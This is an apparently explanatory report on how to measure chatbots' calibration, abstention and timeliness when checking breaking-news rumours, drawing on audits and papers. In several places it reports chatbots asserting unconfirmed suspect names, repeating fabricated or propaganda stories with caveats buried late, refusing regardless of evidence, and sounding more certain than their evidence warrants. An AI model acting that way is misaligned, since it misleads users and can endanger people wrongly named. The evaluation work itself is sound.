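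The phrases covered a narrow range of confidence. For GPT-5, the standard deviation across phrases was about 16% of the average, which would be 13 points around an average of 80%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was half that. The phrases also meant different things in different subjects. Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average confidence to predict GPT-5's confidence in new answers. Their predictions were off by 11 points when the new answers came from the same set of questions and by 26 points when they came from a different set. A scale based on trivia questions may therefore be misleading for news.

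Models also hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one that found models tend to put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. If that also happens with news, people asking about a nearby attack would get fewer warnings of uncertainty than people asking about a minor story.

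### Repeated runs and token probabilities

An evaluator can also estimate confidence by asking the same question many times and counting the verdicts. If 14 of 20 fresh runs call a claim true, the estimate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

The bigger problem is that agreement between runs measures how stable the answer is, and a stable answer can rest on weak evidence. At 4:30 pm on the day of the Kirk shooting, all 20 runs might have found the same official statements and called the custody claim true, but the evidence did not justify certainty. Meyer and colleagues found similar errors on 100 trivia questions. They compared each answer with three further runs, and in six of the 17 cases where the answer was wrong, all three runs repeated it.

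Estimating confidence from token probabilities requires access to the model's calculations. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The evaluator asks for a one-word verdict and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the model's estimated confidence that the claim is true is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Lu and Setiawan measured Qwen3-14B's confidence this way in their study of hindsight.

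Most commercial APIs do not supply these probabilities. The method also suits only models that answer immediately, because a model that reasons at length has usually reached its verdict before it writes the final word. Even then, the score depends on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang changed only that text and kept each answer fixed, the average token score was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

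Studies differ on whether token probabilities or stated numbers are better calibrated. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set that Kim and Kang tested, the answer depended on the prompt. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that, on three fact-checking datasets, combining token probabilities with the consistency of the model's reasoning gave better calibration than asking the model for a number. For most consumer chatbots, though, an evaluator has to rely on stated numbers, wording and repeated runs.

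### Why the number may not match the tone

A probability requested after a reply may differ considerably from how confident the reply sounded. Grok cited "verified reports" that Michael Mallinson was the alleged suspect. If an evaluator had then asked it for a probability, an answer of 60% would have looked fairly cautious, but people who had read the original reply would not have seen that number.

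In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) found a mismatch between how certain GPT-4 was of its fact-checks and how assertive it sounded. They had it judge political statements from PolitiFact, explain each verdict and give an uncertainty score. A second model, trained on human ratings, scored how assertive each explanation sounded. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

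They also surveyed 467 Americans to check the automatic ratings of tone. The readers' ratings broadly agreed with the automatic ones (a correlation of 0.59) but were only weakly related to GPT-4's certainty (0.15). The second correlation was weak partly because the researchers had deliberately made some explanations more or less assertive, but it was still only 0.19 for explanations at the middle level of assertiveness.

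Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, calculate the mismatch for each reply:

Faithfulness = 1 − average gap between how decisive each statement sounds and how consistently the model repeats it

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. If a chatbot flatly states a claim (1.0) but only 12 of 20 further runs support it (0.6), the faithfulness score is 0.6. The 16 models tested largely failed to match how confident they sounded to how consistent their answers were. However, a chatbot that firmly repeated the same false rumour in every run would score 1, so this measure can't replace checking answers against what turned out to be true.

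Readers are poor at judging from a confident explanation whether an answer is accurate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each was to be correct. Their ratings would rank a right answer above a wrong one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' token probabilities. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Readers judged accuracy better when the wording matched the model's confidence, so tone can be informative.

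To measure what users were told, an evaluator should score the original reply. Several readers who don't know the outcome can each estimate the probability the reply conveys, and the average of their estimates is used as the chatbot's probability. The evaluator can also score the probability the chatbot gives when asked for one separately, but should report the two scores side by side.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

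For a set of N claims, let p be the probability given to a claim, and let y be 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. In these terms, the Brier score is:

Brier score = sum of (p − y)² ÷ N

The logarithmic score uses the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, which is p for a true claim and 1 − p for a false one:

Logarithmic score = −(sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities) ÷ N

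A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability of being true to each of 20 claims, and 12 prove true. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each of the 12 true claims and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each of the eight false ones. These errors total 6.6, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.33. Assigning 50% to every claim, which takes no knowledge, would have given a better score of 0.25.

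| Probability given to all 20 claims | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The best single number was 60% because 60% of the claims were true. This works for any share. If a fraction t of similar claims are true and the model gives each a probability p, its average Brier score will be:

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

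The model's value of p affects only (p − t)², which is zero when p equals t and grows as p moves away in either direction, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse.

The average logarithmic score is −t ln(p) − (1 − t) ln(1 − p). Its slope is (1 − t)/(1 − p) − t/p, which is zero only when p equals t, so the honest probability again gives the best average score.

Many other scores lack this property. If the evaluator averaged the absolute difference between p and y instead of the squared difference, a model that gave each of these 20 claims a probability of 100% would score 0.40, which is better than the 0.48 it would get by giving each 60%.

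The two scores differ most when a model is almost certain and wrong. Raising the probability of a false claim from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 0.02 to its Brier score but raises its logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9. Giving a false claim 100% makes the logarithmic score infinite, and the average with it, however good the other answers were. An evaluator who uses the logarithmic score should decide in advance to treat 100% as, say, 99.5%. The Brier score is a safer main measure, with the logarithmic score added to expose false certainty.

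Some claims are still undecidable at the deadline, so y is neither 1 nor 0. The evaluator can keep these claims in the test by asking for three probabilities, one each for true, false and undecidable at the deadline, and adding up the squared gaps for all three. A chatbot that gives no verdict can still be scored this way if it supplies the probabilities.

A reasonable probability can still score badly on one claim. The custody claim was false, so an answer of 80% at 4:30 pm would have received a Brier score of 0.64, compared with 0.04 if the claim had been true. If four in five such claims are true, answering 80% on each gives an average score of 0.16, the best possible without a way to tell the true claims from the false ones.

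### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score of 0.24 could come from a well-calibrated model facing difficult claims or a badly calibrated one facing easy claims. To find out which, the evaluator groups the claims by the probability they received and splits the score:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

- **Calibration error** is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share of claims that proved true, averaged over the groups.
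- **Discrimination** is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, averaged in the same way. It measures how well the model separates true claims from false ones.
- **Base-rate uncertainty** is t(1 − t), where t is the overall share of true claims. It is the same for every model tested on those claims.

Each average gives larger groups more weight, and the split is exact if every claim in a group received the same probability.

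In the example, all 20 claims received 90%, so they form one group. The calibration error is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, discrimination is zero, and base-rate uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives a score of 0.33. Giving every claim 60% would remove the calibration error, but it still wouldn't help users decide which claims to believe.

Suppose another model gives 90% to ten of the same claims, of which nine prove true, and 30% to the other ten, of which three prove true. It is perfectly calibrated and its discrimination is 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. This model is more useful because its readers could tell which rumours were more likely to be true.

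Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that most fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. A model's average confidence can therefore roughly match its overall accuracy even if its confidence in each answer doesn't reliably separate correct answers from wrong ones.

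### Calibration error with few claims

Most studies of language models report expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers by confidence into bins, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, with bins that hold more answers counting for more. In the example of 20 claims, it is 0.30. Since ECE does not show whether a model was too confident or too cautious, Michael and colleagues also report average confidence minus accuracy.

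ECE is unreliable with few claims because chance alone produces gaps between the model's probabilities and the share of claims that turn out true. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 50 claims, with five in each of ten probability bins. A bin with an average probability of 45% would need 2.25 true claims to show no error, so it will always show some. Over many such tests, the model's ECE would average about 0.15, though its true calibration error is zero. With 5,000 claims, it would average about 0.01.

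*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a closely related binned measure, which squares the gaps, has a built-in bias. The bias is negligible only when claims far outnumber bins. Fewer bins reduce noise but can hide errors that cancel within a bin. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the best number of bins grows with the number of claims. For a single crisis with 50 claims, the Brier score and the simple difference between confidence and accuracy are more informative than a ten-bin ECE.

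### When the share of true claims changes

Calibration measured on ordinary claims may not carry over to a crisis, because the share of true claims varies. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018), in *All-in-one*, published an extended version of the PHEME collection of Twitter rumours. Its five largest events were these:

| Event | True | False | Unverified | True, as a share of those settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
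| Sydney siege | 382 | 86 | 54 | 82% |
| Ottawa shooting | 329 | 72 | 69 | 82% |
| Charlie Hebdo shooting | 193 | 116 | 149 | 62% |
| Ferguson unrest | 10 | 8 | 266 | 56% |
| Germanwings plane crash | 94 | 111 | 33 | 46% |

A model that gave every settled rumour an 80% chance of being true would have looked almost perfectly calibrated on the Sydney siege, with a Brier score of 0.15. On the Germanwings crash, the same estimate would have been 34 percentage points too high, and the model would have scored 0.36. These figures are calculated per conversation thread, not per rumour.

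Even a model that weighs evidence carefully can be overconfident when the share of rumours that are true changes. Suppose one kind of eyewitness post is three times as likely to appear when a rumour is true as when it is false. In a crisis where half of all rumours are true, such a post raises the probability that a rumour is true to 75%. In a second crisis, where only a fifth are true, it raises the probability to 43%. A chatbot that has learned to say 75% would be right in the first crisis but far too confident in the second.

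Collections of published fact-checks may cause the opposite error. Among the claims Lu and Setiawan used, about 32% were true in one AVeriTeC sample and 5.5% in the part of QuanTemp++ they set aside for validation. A model calibrated on those claims would probably be too sceptical of claims about events like the Sydney siege.

The change in subject matter can also affect calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models to give better-calibrated confidence. After training, with repeated runs combined, expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.7 points on questions like those in the training data and 18.2 points on unfamiliar ones. Errors were also larger on the unfamiliar questions before training, so some of the difference is probably because those questions were harder.

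The best protection is to test the model on whole events that were not used to adjust it. Kochkina and colleagues trained their rumour classifiers on all but one event, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each event. An evaluator can test corrections to a chatbot's probabilities in the same way. Raw Brier scores from different events are not directly comparable because base-rate uncertainty differs between events. It was 0.15 for the settled Sydney rumours and 0.25 for the Germanwings ones. Comparing two models on the same claims avoids this problem.

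### How much 500 claims are worth

If the 20 claims in the earlier example were independent, the result would be strong evidence of overconfidence. If the model's 90% probabilities were accurate, 12 or fewer claims would prove true in only about one in 2,400 tests. But suppose all eight false claims, such as that the manhunt was over or that police were questioning the gunman, depended on Patel's announcement. The test would then have counted one mistake eight times.

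Scores for claims from the same crisis can be similar because the claims often share sources of error. The same official may be wrong about several of them, or the same failed search may leave a chatbot without evidence on any. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between groups, here crises. A value of 0 means that scores within a crisis are no more alike than scores from different crises, and 1 means that all claims from the same crisis get the same score.

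The formula for its effect is standard in trials that assign whole classes or clinics to a treatment, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* sets it out. With m claims per crisis:

Design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Effective number of claims = total number of claims ÷ design effect

With 10 crises of 50 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 49 = 10.8. The 500 claims therefore carry as much information as about 46 independent ones (500 ÷ 10.8). If a chatbot gets 80% of them right, the usual calculation gives a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 11.5.

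Adding claims from the same crises hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.2, ten crises can never be worth more than 50 independent claims, even with thousands of claims from each. Fifty crises with ten claims each would also total 500 claims but would be worth about 179. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a guide to planning trials, likewise advises that the number of groups usually matters more than their size.

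The figure of 0.2 is only an assumption. Most correlations in educational research fall between 0 and 0.2, but news claims may differ, so evaluators should estimate the correlation from their own data. Even a small correlation matters when each event has many claims. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example with a correlation of 0.01 and 1,000 observations per group, where the true standard error is more than three times the usual one.

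### Reporting uncertainty by event

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this reasoning to tests of language models. The method adds a term to the ordinary standard error for how much scores in the same group rise and fall together. This tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups as well as the number of questions, so a breaking-news test would report, for example, "500 claims from 10 crises".

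Miller's method works best with many groups. With only ten crises, a simpler approach is to calculate one score per crisis and treat the ten scores as the data. Suppose one chatbot's Brier score is better than another's by 0.03 on average, and the standard deviation of the ten differences is also 0.03. The standard error is 0.03 ÷ √10, or about 0.0095. A 95% interval for ten crises extends 2.26 standard errors either way, instead of the usual 1.96, because so few events give only a rough estimate of the variation. The interval for the first chatbot's average advantage is therefore about 0.01 to 0.05.

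Subtracting one chatbot's score from the other's within each crisis, then averaging the differences, makes the comparison more precise because confusing evidence usually worsens both scores. This average gives each crisis equal weight, however many claims it produced. Weighting every claim equally would instead measure the average difference per claim, and one large event could then decide the result.

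For each crisis, the report should list the number of claims, the share that proved true, the average stated probability and each chatbot's Brier score. The evaluator should also recalculate the overall comparison with each crisis left out in turn. If removing the Kirk shooting changes which chatbot scores better, the test has mainly measured how the two handled that event.

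## Scoring restraint and the moment it should end

A chatbot that is unsure about a claim can give a middling probability or withhold its verdict. To score that choice, an evaluator needs both coverage, the share of claims on which the chatbot gives a verdict, and selective risk, the share of those verdicts that prove wrong. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) points out that neither is enough by itself. A chatbot could avoid errors by answering only the easiest claim, or reach full coverage by guessing.

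### Coverage and error rate

Suppose a chatbot gives a verdict and a confidence level for each of 100 claims. The evaluator first counts only the 40 most confident verdicts and treats the rest as withheld, then lowers the confidence threshold to include more.

| Verdicts counted | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 most confident | 38 | 2 | 40% | 5% |
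| 70 most confident | 63 | 7 | 70% | 10% |
| All 100 | 80 | 20 | 100% | 20% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. This one rises from 5% to 20% because the chatbot's less confident verdicts were more often wrong. If its confidence had been unrelated to its accuracy, the error rate would have stayed near 20% at every level of coverage.

A lower curve is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it and by the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage. The error rate at a fixed coverage is easier to interpret, because the area also includes coverage levels at which nobody would run a news chatbot.

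An evaluator can also set an acceptable error rate and measure coverage, the share of questions the model answers, at that rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two ways of measuring the confidence of Qwen-7B, a small open model, on science questions. One uses token likelihoods, and the other has the model check its own answers. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 36.9% with token likelihoods and 27.1% with self-checking. With errors limited to 10%, self-checking raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%.

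Most consumer chatbots give no confidence figures, so an evaluator can plot only a single point for each, showing its coverage and error rate, instead of a curve. A chatbot with higher coverage and a lower error rate than another is better. If it has higher coverage and a higher error rate, the two points aren't enough to tell which is better. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing systems at matched coverage. Suppose a bold chatbot gives verdicts on 90% of claims with a 15% error rate, and a cautious one on 50% with an 8% error rate. If the bold chatbot also supplies confidence figures, the evaluator can keep only its most confident verdicts, down to 50% coverage, and recalculate the error rate. A result of 4% would show that the bold chatbot was more accurate at the same coverage and had a higher overall error rate because it answered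 too often.

During breaking news, a chatbot shouldn't give a verdict on every claim, because the evidence can't settle some of them. Suppose 31 of 100 claims are still open. One chatbot withholds its verdict on exactly those 31. Another gives confident verdicts on all 31 and withholds its verdict on 31 claims that the evidence had already settled. Both give verdicts on 69 claims, so both have 69% coverage. The evaluator should therefore use the evidence labels to report both how often the chatbot gave a verdict on an open claim and how often it withheld one on a settled claim.

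### Withholding a verdict well

Before calculating coverage, the evaluator has to decide which replies contain a verdict. Here are four invented replies to someone who asked, on the evening of the Kirk shooting, whether Michael Mallinson was the gunman.

| Reply | Kind | Verdict given |
|---|---|---|
| "Police have not named a suspect, and I found no credible report that names Mallinson. An official identification would settle it." | Useful restraint | None |
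| "I can't discuss ongoing investigations." | Refusal | None |
| "Details can change quickly, so check trusted sources." | Blanket hedging | None |
| "Mallinson is reportedly the suspect, though this is unconfirmed." | Implied verdict | "True" |

A chatbot that shows useful restraint tells the user what is known, what isn't and what would settle the question. An evaluator can mark each as present or absent, then check whether the stated facts were correct at the time. A refusal might avoid harm, but the user learns nothing about the rumour. The refusal may also be unrelated to the evidence, since a chatbot that never discusses investigations would still refuse after the police had named someone.

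Blanket hedging is hard to recognise from one reply, so the evaluator can also ask about settled claims. If the AI gives the same warning for those, the warning is not a sign of how strong the evidence is for the breaking news claim.

A reply that implies a verdict counts toward coverage, whatever caution it contains. Huo reports an example from a 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI replied that the claim came from the French magazine Le Point and set out what had "been reported", but the magazine had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph and again at the end, and many readers would have stopped before then.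 To check whether such a caveat has any effect, evaluators could ask several people to read the reply as they normally would and then say whether it presents the claim as true.

A chatbot can also withhold part of an answer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies methods that replace an uncertain detail with a vaguer statement instead of deleting it. On the evening of the Al-Ahli explosion, a chatbot could have said that many people had died without endorsing the figure of 500. The evaluator should mark the vaguer statement as the verdict and record how much detail was lost, because otherwise a chatbot could score well by saying only that something had happened in Gaza.

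### A price for wrong verdicts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

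Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and tell the model about it. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering improves the expected score only above the threshold. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. The paper's figure of 2 for the 0.75 threshold is a misprint.

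Applied to the 100 claims above, the rule gives these total scores:

| Verdicts given | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, of which 38 right | 36 | 32 | **20** |
| 70, of which 63 right | 56 | **42** | 0 |
| 100, of which 80 right | **60** | 20 | −100 |

At a threshold of 0.9, answering everything scores 80 − (20 × 9) = −100, while answering only the 40 safest claims scores 38 − (2 × 9) = 20. The chatbot's ability is the same in every row, but the penalty determines where on its risk–coverage curve it should operate.

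Always withholding a verdict scores zero under this rule. That avoids the problem with LiveFact, where always answering "Ambiguous" scored 84.2% at the earliest date. When the evidence can't yet settle a claim, the evaluator can apply the penalty to any firm verdict, including one that later proves right. The evaluator should report scores against the outcome label separately.

The revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature in 2026, tested a simple way to make models more careful on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two replies disagreed. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, so the change would look like a loss in a ranking by accuracy. But its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, which raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 with a penalty of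 1 for each wrong answer.

The researchers also stated the threshold in the question. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all withheld more answers as it rose, but still too few. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so withholding every answer would have scored higher. The questions had known answers, so this tests whether models can detect gaps in their own knowledge, but a model in a crisis must also detect when nobody has the answer yet.

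Stating a threshold doesn't work with every model or method. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* added thresholds of 10, 50 and 90 to the prompts for two methods of removing doubtful statements, using OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The results clustered together, and errors didn't consistently decrease as coverage fell. Evaluators should therefore check that the threshold changes a model's behaviour before treating its answers as a response to the stated penalty.

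### Who decides how sure is sure enough

People who ask a chatbot about a rumour rarely state a confidence threshold, so the model's training and the company's instructions usually determine it. The resulting threshold can be low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that Google's Gemma 27B, given no threshold, answered whenever its confidence was above about 39%. Under the penalty rule, that would be the right policy only if a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points, less than a right answer earned.

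No single threshold suits every claim in a crisis. Falsely confirming that a named man is the gunman could put him in danger, while a user who gets no name can wait for the police to release one. A threshold of 0.99, with a penalty of 99, might be reasonable for confirming a gunman's name.

For a claim that officials have ordered a street to evacuate, the balance is different. Wrongly calling the order real may cause a wasted journey, whereas wrongly calling it fake could cost lives. The evaluator might set the threshold at 0.6 for "true" and 0.99 for "false". Withholding a verdict isn't harmless either, because the user may stay at home. If a wrong verdict costs L points and an abstention costs a points, giving a verdict pays when:

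p > (L − a) ÷ (L + 1)

With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining, the threshold is 0.9. Deducting 1 point for an abstention lowers it to 0.8. A larger deduction could reward a chatbot for calling an order real when it probably isn't, so it would be better to give credit for a third kind of reply, in which the chatbot says it has seen the warning but can't confirm it, and directs the user to the emergency service that can.

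Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They prefer stated thresholds, even if these are somewhat arbitrary. That makes sense for a general test of language models, where nobody can estimate the harm of 4,000 trivia errors. A crisis test has fewer kinds of claim, so the harm is easier to estimate, and penalizing a wrongly named suspect the same as a wrong trivia answer would imply that the two errors are equally harmful.

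The user is a poor judge of the threshold for naming a suspect because a mistake would harm someone else, and the company that runs the chatbot has an interest in the result. An evaluator could ask emergency managers, crime reporters and lawyers to propose a threshold for each type of claim, then publish the thresholds before marking any answers. Reporting scores at several thresholds would show whether the choice affects the results. If the same chatbot leads at all of them, people who disagree about how harmful a mistake is can still agree that it ranks first.

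The choice may also affect how companies train their models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty produces only one balance between accuracy and coverage. A model trained this way might apply the same caution to the suspect's name as to the evacuation order.

### Fewer refusals, more falsehoods

The best-known figures on restraint in news come from NewsGuard, which tested ten leading chatbots in August 2025 on false claims then circulating about politics, health, international affairs and companies. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard writes three prompts for each of ten claims: a neutral question, a prompt that assumes the claim is true, and one meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Analysts mark each chatbot's 30 replies as debunks, non-responses or misinformation. A reply that repeats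 the claim with only a caveat counts as misinformation.

The table combines figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) with figures from its audits of eleven chatbots earlier that summer.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Non-response | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
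| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's headline finding was that chatbots repeated falsehoods nearly twice as often, which it blames on both their greater readiness to answer and web search, saying that they began treating unreliable pages as credible. Debunks also rose, by 14 points, and NewsGuard's (2025) broader failure rate, which includes refusals, fell from 49% to 35%.

Under the penalty rule, this disagreement depends on the threshold. From 2024 to 2025, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while debunks rose by 14 and falsehoods by 17, so the additional answers were right about 45% of the time. The 2025 chatbots therefore score better than those of 2024 only if the threshold is below about 0.45. At a threshold of 0.9, the score per 100 prompts falls from −111 in 2024 to −250 in 2025. For a rumour that names a suspect, the earlier chatbots' tendency to refuse was much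 safer.

The summer audits make the size of the change less certain. The rate of repeated falsehoods rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) records a fall in the combined failure rate from 40% to 25% in one month. The claims change from audit to audit, and ten is a small sample, however many prompts and chatbots the company uses. Non-responses declined much more steadily.

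Results for individual chatbots are weaker still. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate of false information rose from 7% to 17%, but with 30 prompts, that is a rise from two replies to five. The averages also include prompts that deliberately seek misinformation, so they are a poor estimate of how often chatbots give false information to someone who sincerely asks whether a claim is true.

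NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It supplies data that AI companies use to adjust their models and build safeguards, and its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* advertises custom tests. The same page describes non-responses as "continuing to avoid the problem". This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how the company defines failure. Its example of a non-response is "I do not have enough context to make a judgment", which is a failure when fact-checkers have already disproved the claim but may be the correct answer in the first hour after a shooting.

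### The 2026 test with NPR

NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots in mid-July 2026, and NPR published the results in August. They chose 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their supporters had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard manually entered the 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. Across the 180 replies, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time on average.

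NPR checked whether each reply opened with a direct and accurate answer, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and reached the right conclusion. A reply had to do all three to count as a debunk. A reply that did none was a complete failure, and one that did only some was "muddled", which also counted as a failure. The rules helpfully score the opening separately from the conclusion, so a late caveat can't turn a misleading answer into a debunk.

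The result is not evidence of improvement over the 65% debunked in August 2025, because the 2026 test used different claims and fewer chatbots, and left out the prompts written to extract misinformation. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use, and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links. The first objection limits what we can conclude about everyday accuracy, but it has less force for a test of whether foreign propaganda gets through.

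Another audit that month shows why refusals should be counted separately. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from Chinese chatbots declining to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, whatever the evidence. A single failure rate can't distinguish these refusals from repeating propaganda or from sensible caution.

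All of these tests used false claims, so they can't reveal excessive doubt. A chatbot that replied "false" to everything would get a perfect score, but it would also have denied the Maduro raid. Huo describes neutral and leading questions about the same false stories, which test the effect of wording but not excessive doubt. Pairing each false claim with a true one from the same event that sounds just as unlikely would fix this, because always answering "false" would then score 50%.

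### Finding when restraint should end

A chatbot was right to withhold a verdict on Mallinson on Wednesday evening, but it should have given one by Friday morning, when officials named Tyler Robinson. An evaluator can use the saved evidence to find when the evidence label changed, then measure how long the chatbot took to give the right verdict. If the evidence settled the claim at 7 am and the chatbot first gave the right verdict at 9:30, the delay was two and a half hours. Measuring from the first appearance of the rumour would penalise the chatbot for the time when nobody could know whether it was true.

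The delay means little without the rate of premature verdicts, because a chatbot that immediately confirms every rumour will have no delay on the true ones. If a chatbot never gives the right verdict on a claim, the evaluator should record that claim as unresolved at the deadline. Dropping such claims would make a chatbot look faster for failing on the hardest ones.

A chatbot may also need to start withholding judgment again, as when Patel withdrew his announcement of an arrest. The evaluator should measure separately how long a chatbot takes to withdraw its verdict, since a chatbot that accepts news quickly may still be slow to retract it.

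How precisely the evaluator can measure these delays depends on how often they ask. If they ask every 15 minutes, they can place a change only within a 15-minute window.

### Earlier ways of scoring delay

Researchers developed formulas for late decisions before people used chatbots to check news. One comes from programs that read a person's social media posts in order and raise an alert at signs of depression. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out the early risk detection error, or ERDE, which Losada and Crestani proposed in 2016. A missed case costs 1 and a false alarm about 0.13. A correct alert after k posts, with a deadline of o posts, costs:

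1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o))

The penalty rises steeply around the deadline. With a deadline of 50 posts, the penalty is less than 0.01 for an alert after 45 posts, 0.5 after 50, and more than 0.99 after 55, which is nearly as high as for missing the case altogether. The eRisk competition still used this measure in 2026, according to *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026).

Three features make the eRisk measure unsuitable for rumours without changes. An eRisk alert is final, whereas a chatbot must be able to revise a verdict. The low penalty for a false alarm is based on the share of depressed people in the original test, 52 out of 401, and would be absurdly low for falsely naming a gunman. The measure also counts delay from the first post, even if that post contains no sign of illness. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) makes the related point that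 waiting may be reasonable while the signals are weak.

Another measure multiplies F1, which combines precision and recall, by a speed factor. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) defines speed as 1 minus the median delay penalty among successful detections. With an F1 of 0.8 and a median penalty of 0.25, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But long delays may not affect the median. If a chatbot corrects 60% of false rumours immediately and takes a week to correct the other 40%, its median delay is still zero.

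The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests of search systems, dealt with silence more directly. Its 2015 Microblog track asked programs to watch Twitter and send users relevant new posts. The track merged with another in 2016 (Lin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2017, *Overview of the TREC 2017 Real-Time Summarization Track*). The 2017 test ran live for eight days, and a central server recorded when each program submitted a post. The programs had to find relevant posts but did not have to judge whether the posts were true.

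The 2015 rules cut the credit for a relevant post by one percentage point per minute of delay, so a post sent 30 minutes late earned 70% and one sent 100 minutes late earned nothing. On a "silent day", when no posts were relevant to a user's topic, a program got full marks for sending nothing and zero for sending anything. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems*, found that a program that never sent anything would have scored 0.2471 and beaten most entrants.

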